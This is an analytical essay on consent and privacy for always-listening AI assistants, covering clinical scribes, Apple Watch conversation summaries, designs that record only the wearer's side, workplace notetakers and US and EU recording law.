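Ambient scribes provide the best evidence of how people respond when recording becomes routine, because doctors now use them with patients who never signed up for a study. In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 family doctors in the UK for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 141 of whom were using a scribe. Among the 89 who routinely asked for consent, 79 said no more than 10% of their patients declined.

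Other reports suggest that refusal is even rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate of under 0.5% at Kaiser, a large US health system. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors asked for consent in 21 cases and received it every time. By the Wilson method, this result is compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 15%.

These patients agreed far more often than respondents to the New York survey, only 55% of whom accepted a scribe after reading a full explanation. Real patients may hear much less about where their data goes. They also stand to get a more attentive doctor, and the person asking is about to examine them. Several New York physicians said their patients were glad to help, and one quoted patients as saying, "Anything to help you, Doc." Their agreement is genuine, but it expresses affection for the doctor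 more than a view about recording.

The low refusal rates also leave out patients who never had the chance to refuse. In the UK survey, 52 of the 141 doctors who used scribes did not routinely ask for consent. One saw no difference between a scribe and the dictation machine she had always used for referral letters without asking anyone. Another cited notices around the practice and on the desks. The doctors also estimated refusals from memory, and as early users of scribes, they may view the technology favorably.

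Even doctors who ask for consent may not ask every patient. Some of the New York clinicians used a "gut feeling" to pick out "the patients who won't like it". Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, leaves the scribe off for 15 who she expects would object, and asks the other 85. If 5 of them decline, her refusal rate is about 6%. If her instinct about the 15 was right, 20% of her patients did not want the scribe. Leaving it off for those 15 was considerate, but it makes the scribe look more popular than it is.

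Family doctors in the Toronto area described similar decisions in interviews for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. One usually didn't mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments with patients she hadn't used it with before, because she didn't want to add to their stress. Asking also takes time. A doctor at a rural walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. That gives a doctor good reason to shorten the explanation or skip it.

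One Toronto doctor had a patient who agreed to the scribe but partway through asked for it to be turned off. The doctor said such requests usually came from people in a vulnerable, stressful situation. Another doctor offered to delete the recording afterward, but the patient "just didn't want it recorded". The doctor thought the patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion of him or writing a note about him. A delete button would not have helped this patient, because he objected to the scribe's presence rather than to how long it kept the data.

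A clinic that records only a patient's answer at the start of a visit would still count the patient as agreeing if they later asked for the scribe to be turned off. It would also miss patients who leave the scribe on but say less. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors said they suspected patients disclosed less when a scribe was present, but the researchers did not interview patients.

Official guidance doesn't always require a decision from the patient. Atiku found that documents about scribes are more consistent about informing patients than about asking for their consent. Australian guidance allows clinics to disclose the use of AI on waiting-room posters, while a checklist from Saskatchewan in Canada calls for express written consent. A poster can make a scribe seem normal, but it doesn't give patients a moment to say no. Atiku also argues that the guidance doesn't fully settle who does the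 extra work when somebody refuses. If the doctor must then type the notes, patients may notice that their refusal is inconvenient.

Clinics could get a more accurate refusal rate by asking everybody. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* describes a hospital in the southeastern United States that does this for cameras and sensors in patients' rooms, which can monitor audio and video. Staff approach every admitted patient, so they can't skip the ones they expect to object. The consent form states that refusing will not affect care, that patients can withdraw at any time, and that outside partners may use the data to develop technology.

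However, staff usually begin this process during routine admission or emergency care, when patients may have more urgent concerns. One signature also covers future stays unless the patient withdraws consent, so someone who signed in the emergency department could return a year later with a different illness and still have consent on file. Kathiramalai and colleagues recommend that clinics using ambient AI ask patients again rather than rely on a single authorization, and track how many opt out over time.

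## Consent of the other people in the conversation

Someone who turns on an assistant in a café also decides for the person they are talking to, the waiter and anyone talking loudly at the next table, whereas a patient who signs a hospital's consent form agrees only for herself. The user gets the suggestions, while the others lose some privacy and may never learn that there was a decision to make.

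### Four conversations

How unfair this is depends on where the microphone is. The table compares four ordinary settings.

| Setting | What the user gets | What others could lose | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team meeting | A record of who agreed to do what | The freedom to suggest a bad idea or complain about a deadline | Object in front of colleagues, or leave |
| Dinner with friends | The name of a film someone recommended | Control over something they said in confidence | Ask a friend to turn it off |
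| Shop counter | A reminder of what the barista suggested | The privacy of small talk with other customers | They can't, unless they know about the device |
| Therapy call in the next room | Nothing | Some of the most private things they ever say | They can't, unless they know about the device |

Listening is easiest to defend in meetings because everyone can use the notes. For example, a junior employee may be glad to have a record of her manager agreeing to a later deadline.

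The larger the group, the more likely it is to include someone who minds a listening assistant, even when most people don't. Suppose Dana eats dinner with five friends, and the CrossTalk result is exactly right, so that 92.3% of people are comfortable with the assistant. If each friend's view is independent of the others', the chance that all five are comfortable is 0.923⁵, or about 67%. If the true share is two-thirds, the bottom of the interval for CrossTalk, the chance falls to 13%. Friends tend to think alike, so the chance that all five are comfortable is probably higher in both cases.

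At the shop counter, the barista can't walk away, and the customers behind Dana have no reason to look at her wrist and notice the device. The user gets nothing from having the assistant listen to the therapy call, so it isn't really a trade-off. The therapist is a bystander too, and the patient may be talking about a parent or an ex-husband who isn't in the conversation.

The privacy calculus counts only the user's gains and losses, and one way to repair it is to count everyone's. This would rule out recording a therapy call if the harm to others outweighed the benefit to the user, but it could also approve a dinner recording that slightly helps five people and seriously harms a sixth. Asking everyone for consent protects the sixth person by giving each guest a veto, but a veto can also be unfair, since one guest could stop a deaf friend from using live captions. Asking about captions and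 records separately would help, because a guest might accept captions, which need the words for only a few seconds, but refuse a searchable record that keeps them for months.

### What the Apple Watch captures

Apple announced two listening features for its Series 12 and Ultra 4 watches in September 2026. Live Rewind shows the wearer what somebody just said, and Siri Recap summarizes conversations throughout the day. In Apple's demonstration of Live Rewind, a waitress lists the specials too quickly, and a diner reads her words on his watch. Dr. Drang (2026), in *New Apple Watches have ears*, doubted that restaurant staff would mind this use, but pointed out that nobody near the watch is asked for permission.

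The table summarizes Apple's account of the two features.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A double press of the watch's crown | The wearer, or a schedule based on time or place |
| What it produces | The text of the last 15 seconds of speech | Brief summaries, with no transcript for the wearer to read |
| Where processing happens | On the watch and iPhone | On the watch and iPhone, then on Apple's servers |
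| How long the text lasts | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it | Up to seven days with automatic deletion on, or longer if the wearer saves it |
| Signal to people nearby | A chime, an animation and a microphone symbol | None listed |

Both features are off until the wearer turns them on. Apple says neither creates an audio recording. The sound goes into a sealed-off part of the chip that the wearer, other apps and Apple cannot access, and the chip deletes it after processing. For Siri Recap, the iPhone transcribes the speech and condenses it to less than half its length, removing filler and signs of the speaker's tone. Apple's servers turn this shorter text into a summary, and Apple says they keep nothing. Encryption prevents anyone but the wearer from reading the summaries in the Siri app.

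These measures mostly protect the conversation from Apple and from hackers. They do much less to protect it from the wearer, who may be the person a bystander worries about most. The wearer can keep a summary indefinitely or export it to another app, and the other speakers cannot see or delete it.

Apple has some safeguards for people nearby. Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, although a summary may include a name that someone said aloud. The feature is designed to leave out financial details, government ID numbers and login information, but Apple warns that the filter may miss some. Apple's list of information to omit doesn't mention medical conditions, so a summary could presumably include Luis's seizure. Apple also asks wearers to consider whether conversations around them might be private.

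Neither feature is in general release. They first appeared on November 3 in a test version of the watch's software for developers (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reported on December 7 that they were still in beta and that Apple had given no firm date for a wider release. They will be for adults only and in English at first.

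### A café and a therapy session

For the news site 404 Media, Cox wore a Series 12 watch with the test software throughout Thanksgiving weekend and then to a café. Ten minutes after Cox chatted with the barista, a summary appeared that included the barista's method for getting a video game cheaply. Cox then sat typing in a corner while the barista served other people. The watch summarized those conversations too, including customers' holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard some of these details.

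At home, the watch captured parts of a phone call that Cox's partner took in another room. It also summarized the partner's therapy session, including specifics of the discussion, and the partner reacted with "Oh Jesus" on seeing the screen.

This was one person's test of unfinished software, so it can't show how often such captures happen, and Apple may reduce them before release. But several safeguards would not have helped even if they had worked perfectly. The partner could still have objected to the summary even though no audio was kept. Leaving out speakers' names offers little protection in a home with two people, because Cox knew whose therapy session it was.

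Apple says that Siri Recap favors the wearer's own conversations by using signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are. Those signals can easily be misleading. For example, a barista who talks at length across a quiet café may come through more clearly than a wearer who mumbles "thanks".

The watch could store a model of the wearer's voice and discard any conversation in which that voice never appears. But as Tangermann reports, citing The Verge's reviewer Victoria Song, Siri Recap doesn't train on the wearer's voice, which makes it much harder for Siri to detect when the wearer is having a conversation. As a result, one reviewer got summaries of TikTok videos. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly found after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limited the feature's usefulness.

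A measure that protects the wearer's privacy can expose other people. Without a model of the wearer's voice, Apple has one less piece of biometric data about its customer, but the watch is more likely to summarize a stranger's conversation. Adding the model might create little extra privacy risk for the wearer, since iPhones already keep one on the device to recognize who is saying "Hey Siri".

A voice model that lets the watch separate the wearer's speech from everyone else's would also effectively identify both speakers in a conversation between Dana and Luis. Apple would have to discard that information after checking whether the wearer was taking part. The watch would also skip a lecture if the wearer stayed silent, even though Apple wants Siri Recap to summarize lectures.

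### Recording only the wearer's side

A more cautious design leaves out everyone else's speech. *Augmenting Conversations Using Dual–Purpose Speech* (Lyons, Skeels and colleagues, 2004) describes three programs that relied on the user's side of the conversation. The user wore a noise-canceling microphone near the mouth, which greatly reduced or removed the other person's voice, and held down a button while saying anything meant for the computer.

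In one example, Alice asks Bob for a meeting next week. Bob presses a button and says, "Next week you said?", and his calendar jumps to that week. When she suggests Monday, he repeats "Monday" and the calendar shows that day. They settle on Tuesday, and when he offers to pencil her in at one, the program creates the appointment. To Alice, this sounds like someone politely confirming the details. Another program saved short clips, so if Bob's boss told him a phone number in the corridor, he could keep it by repeating it aloud.

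The drawback is that Bob must notice what matters, press the button and repeat it in words the computer can use. Speech recognition has improved enormously since 2004, so he would no longer need to stick to a small set of phrases, but a program that never hears Alice still depends on him to pass on what she said. It can't spot opportunities he overlooks, which people would mainly want an always-listening assistant to do.

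This method also protects Luis's voice better than his private information. If Dana says, "So you can't drive until spring because of the seizure?", the microphone picks up his medical news in her voice. Luis probably wouldn't realize why she was repeating it. Lyons and colleagues expected conversation partners not to notice when a user repeated something for the computer to pick up. This makes the conversation smoother, but the partner doesn't know that the computer is capturing what they said.

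### Filling in the other side

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed one speaker from two-person conversations, then asked models to summarize what was left or guess the missing lines. The models could write good summaries directly from one side, including for spoken conversations. An assistant could therefore give Dana useful notes without processing anything Luis said.

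Guessing the missing lines went less well, although the guesses often sounded convincing. Sixteen people read short excerpts and chose whether the real line or one written by Anthropic's Claude fitted better. Another model, GPT-4o, scored from 1 to 5 how closely Claude's lines matched the meaning of the real ones. The ranges in the last column come from giving Claude different amounts of context.

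| Conversations | Judges preferred the real line | Judges preferred Claude's line | Match in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written everyday dialogues | 28% | 32% | 1.8–2.6 |
| Written travel and booking requests | 12% | 56% | 2.5–3.0 |
| Spoken role-play of such requests | 16% | 29% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Unscripted video chats | 11% | 40% | 1.2–1.6 |

In the remaining excerpts, the judges saw no difference or disagreed with each other. In the last row, which is closest to a café conversation, judges preferred Claude's line nearly four times as often as the real one, but its meaning was usually wrong. Real conversation is full of interruptions and one-word answers, so an invented line can seem more natural than what the person said.

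Recording only the user's side of a conversation protects the other person, but an assistant can undo part of that protection by inferring what they said. Suppose Dana is talking to Luis, and her microphone catches only "When did it happen?", "And the doctor says not until spring?" and "Don't worry, I'll drive." If the assistant correctly infers that Luis had a seizure, it has recovered information that the microphone didn't capture. If it guesses that he broke his leg or had a heart attack, it has created a false medical record that Luis doesn't know about and can't correct.

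Even the timing of Luis's speech can help a model guess what he said. In the video chats, telling Claude how long each missing line was raised its score for meaning from 1.19 to 1.62. That is still low, but the increase suggests a device should discard the length of a bystander's remarks as well as the words. A push-to-talk button would do this automatically, because the computer receives only the phrases the user selects.

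To produce useful notes without guesswork, a maker could have the assistant summarize only the wearer's side and leave gaps where information is missing. Ebert and colleagues told Claude to write "xxxx" in place of details it couldn't determine. This reduced invented details in all four sets of conversations, though only slightly in the two spoken ones.

### Waiting, signaling and asking

An assistant could also record both sides of a conversation, but only after the wearer speaks. For example, it might keep speech from the moment it recognizes Dana's voice until a minute after her last remark. Under this rule, a watch would not have recorded the therapy session or most of the barista's conversations with other customers. The watch would need a model of the wearer's voice, and it would miss whatever Luis said before Dana replied unless it kept a short buffer. It would also record the next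 customer's order if Dana had just thanked the barista. Once Dana and Luis were talking, it would record him as fully as any other assistant would.

Signals give people a chance to object if they notice them in time. Live Rewind's chime sounds even when the watch is on silent, but Dellinger (2026) observes in *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch* that the conversation has already happened by then. Siri Recap notifies the wearer when it starts on a schedule, but this doesn't alert other people nearby, such as a barista. A light on the watch could alert somebody across a dinner table, but not a person on the phone in another room, whose voice the microphone can easily pick up because sound travels around corners better than light does.

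Asking first is the only one of these methods that lets people refuse before the device captures anything. Dana can ask her friends at dinner, though they may find it hard to say no to her face. At a shop counter, she would have to ask the barista and every customer in earshot, which would be unreasonable just to remember a coffee recommendation. She can't ask someone in the next room if she doesn't know the watch can hear them. Where asking is impractical, she could set the assistant not to run. Apple lets wearers exclude places and times, so they could turn off Siri Recap at home, but they have to think of other people in advance.

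### What bystanders want and what wearers will offer

Wearers and bystanders disagree about how much protection is reasonable, at least for cameras. *Mind the Gap*, the 2026 study of camera glasses, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 potential bystanders in China. Participants considered scenarios that varied by place and by whether the wearer and bystander knew each other. Wearers said what information and protection they were willing to provide, and bystanders said what they expected.

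Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of their data than wearers were willing to give, and were more likely to expect wearers to ask for consent beforehand. The gap was wider in sensitive settings, where 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action. Participants were responding to imagined situations, so some might do nothing when they met a real wearer.

The researchers also interviewed 20 people about twelve ways of protecting bystanders and found a drawback to each general approach. A signal that bystanders can't miss disrupts the conversation. Tools that let bystanders refuse make them responsible for protecting themselves, and automatic protection takes decisions away from the people involved. Holding wearers accountable may require people to identify themselves, so they lose some privacy too. They recommend matching the method to the place, with simple signals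 in public, negotiation in semi-public places and automatic protection in the most sensitive ones.

No one has run a comparable survey of always-listening assistants, with the same questions for wearers and bystanders. The gap could be smaller for speech, since many people would rather have a stranger keep a summary of their words than a video of their face. It could also be larger, because people can step out of a camera's view but can only be sure of avoiding a microphone by not talking. The paper's recommended approach to sensitive places may also be harder to apply to speech. Glasses can recognize a changing room by its appearance, but an office looks the same whether the people in it are discussing work or a private matter.

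### When a manager starts the notetaker

People in a meeting usually know about the notetaker, so their main problem is how to object. The icon in a Google Meet call doesn't include a request for consent, so anyone who minds has to say so in front of everybody.

The risk of objecting to an AI notetaker depends on rank. A manager can tell a junior employee to turn hers off and get on with the meeting. If the manager starts it, the employee has to explain to the person who writes her appraisal why she doesn't want a record of what she says. A job candidate or a supplier hoping for a contract is in much the same position, and neither has colleagues in the room to back them up.

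When a manager asks "Does anyone mind?" before an AI assistant takes notes on a meeting, silence looks like agreement. Suppose that 3 of the 10 people in the meeting object, and each has a 20% chance of saying so. The chance that none of them speaks up is 0.8³, or about 51%, so in about half of such meetings the manager would sincerely but wrongly believe that everyone was happy. The true figure would depend on the team, and one person's objection might encourage the others, but the manager can't learn it by asking that question.

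Meeting software could let any participant turn off the AI notetaker without revealing who did it. This would protect someone who objected in a team of ten, but in a one-to-one meeting the other person would know who it was. Employees most need the protection in those meetings, where they may be discussing their health or pay. A company could therefore keep the notetaker off in one-to-one meetings unless the junior person starts it.

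Notes can also help the less powerful person. An employee whose manager keeps changing instructions may want a record more than the manager does, and banning notetakers would take that away from her. Whether notes help her depends on who can start them, who receives them and who can correct them. In Google Meet, if an employee neither organized the meeting nor started the notes, her manager may have a record of her remarks that she doesn't have.

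People may say less when they are being recorded, though the evidence is mixed. Some of the New York patients and AutoMeet engineers predicted this, but people may forget about the microphone once they start talking. The Finnish households did become more guarded, though they were also living with cameras. The California students who wore a recorder reported that it barely affected them.

Those students could delete any clip before a researcher heard it, and the researchers had no power over their careers. An employee in a recorded meeting may have neither protection, so the students' experience is weak evidence about hers. Researchers could compare how often junior members disagree with senior ones in the same team's meetings with and without a notetaker, but none of these studies did.

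Self-censorship also makes the assistant less useful to the person who turned it on. If Luis doesn't trust Dana's phone, he may say he would rather not drive but not explain why. Her assistant might then suggest that she drive a hire car on Saturday and that he drive one in November, when he still can't drive. Similarly, if team members hide their doubts, the assistant's notes won't show that half of them expect the plan to fail. An organizer therefore has a selfish reason to find out whether people really agree to the assistant listening.

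### What the law requires

Most US states allow someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. All-party states require everyone's consent. Ebert and colleagues list eleven: California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Lyons and colleagues counted twelve in 2004. Counts vary partly because laws change and partly because some states have different rules for phone and in-person conversations.

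In a one-party consent state, Dana can usually record her own conversation with Luis legally without telling him, even though he hasn't agreed to it. In California, she would need his permission if the conversation was confidential.

If a smartwatch records a barista talking to other customers, one-party consent may not cover the recording, because the wearer wasn't part of the conversation. Whether the law protects that conversation may depend on whether the speakers could reasonably expect privacy. People talking across a café counter know that others can hear them, although they probably don't expect an AI assistant to summarize what they say. A patient who calls a therapist from home has a much stronger claim to privacy. But US federal law prohibits only intentional interception, so it might not apply if the wearer didn't know the watch could pick up a call in another room.

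Apple's strongest legal argument may be that its features never create a recording. Dellinger replies that Apple must still process the whole conversation to summarize it. Dr. Drang asks whether making a transcript is also a way of saving what people said. Apple's argument is stronger for Siri Recap, which gives the wearer only a summary, than for Live Rewind, which can show a person's exact words and let the wearer keep them.

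New Hampshire's Department of Justice told Cox that its data privacy unit was reviewing the technology and had contacted Apple. The department said it was concerned about devices that "capture or retain" audio without people's knowledge or consent, so deleting the audio might not resolve its concern. The review does not establish that anyone broke the law, and no other state had confirmed a review by December 7. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints.

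For now, the legal risk may fall on customers. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) argues that the features leave owners responsible for complying with state wiretapping laws. This is a heavy burden for owners who travel between states. Dr. Drang suggested that Apple should cover the costs of buyers who face legal action over privacy.

European law regulates the use of personal data as well as the act of recording. Ebert and colleagues note that organizations in the EU need a lawful basis to record or transcribe conversations, which is often explicit consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal and household activities, so it may not apply to Dana's own notes about a walking trip. It can still apply to the company that processes them for her. An employer can't simply rely on staff clicking "agree",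 because consent must be freely given and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Apple is not launching either watch feature in the EU at first, though recording law may not be the reason, since both features require the new version of Siri, which Apple is also holding back.

A lawsuit against Otter.ai, which makes a popular meeting notetaker, concerns whether a meeting's host can consent for the guests. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in August 2025. The complaint alleges that Otter's software recorded a Zoom call he took part in without his consent, and that the company uses such recordings to train its speech recognition. Guests like Brewer have no account through which to read the terms or change the settings, as a host who signs up can.
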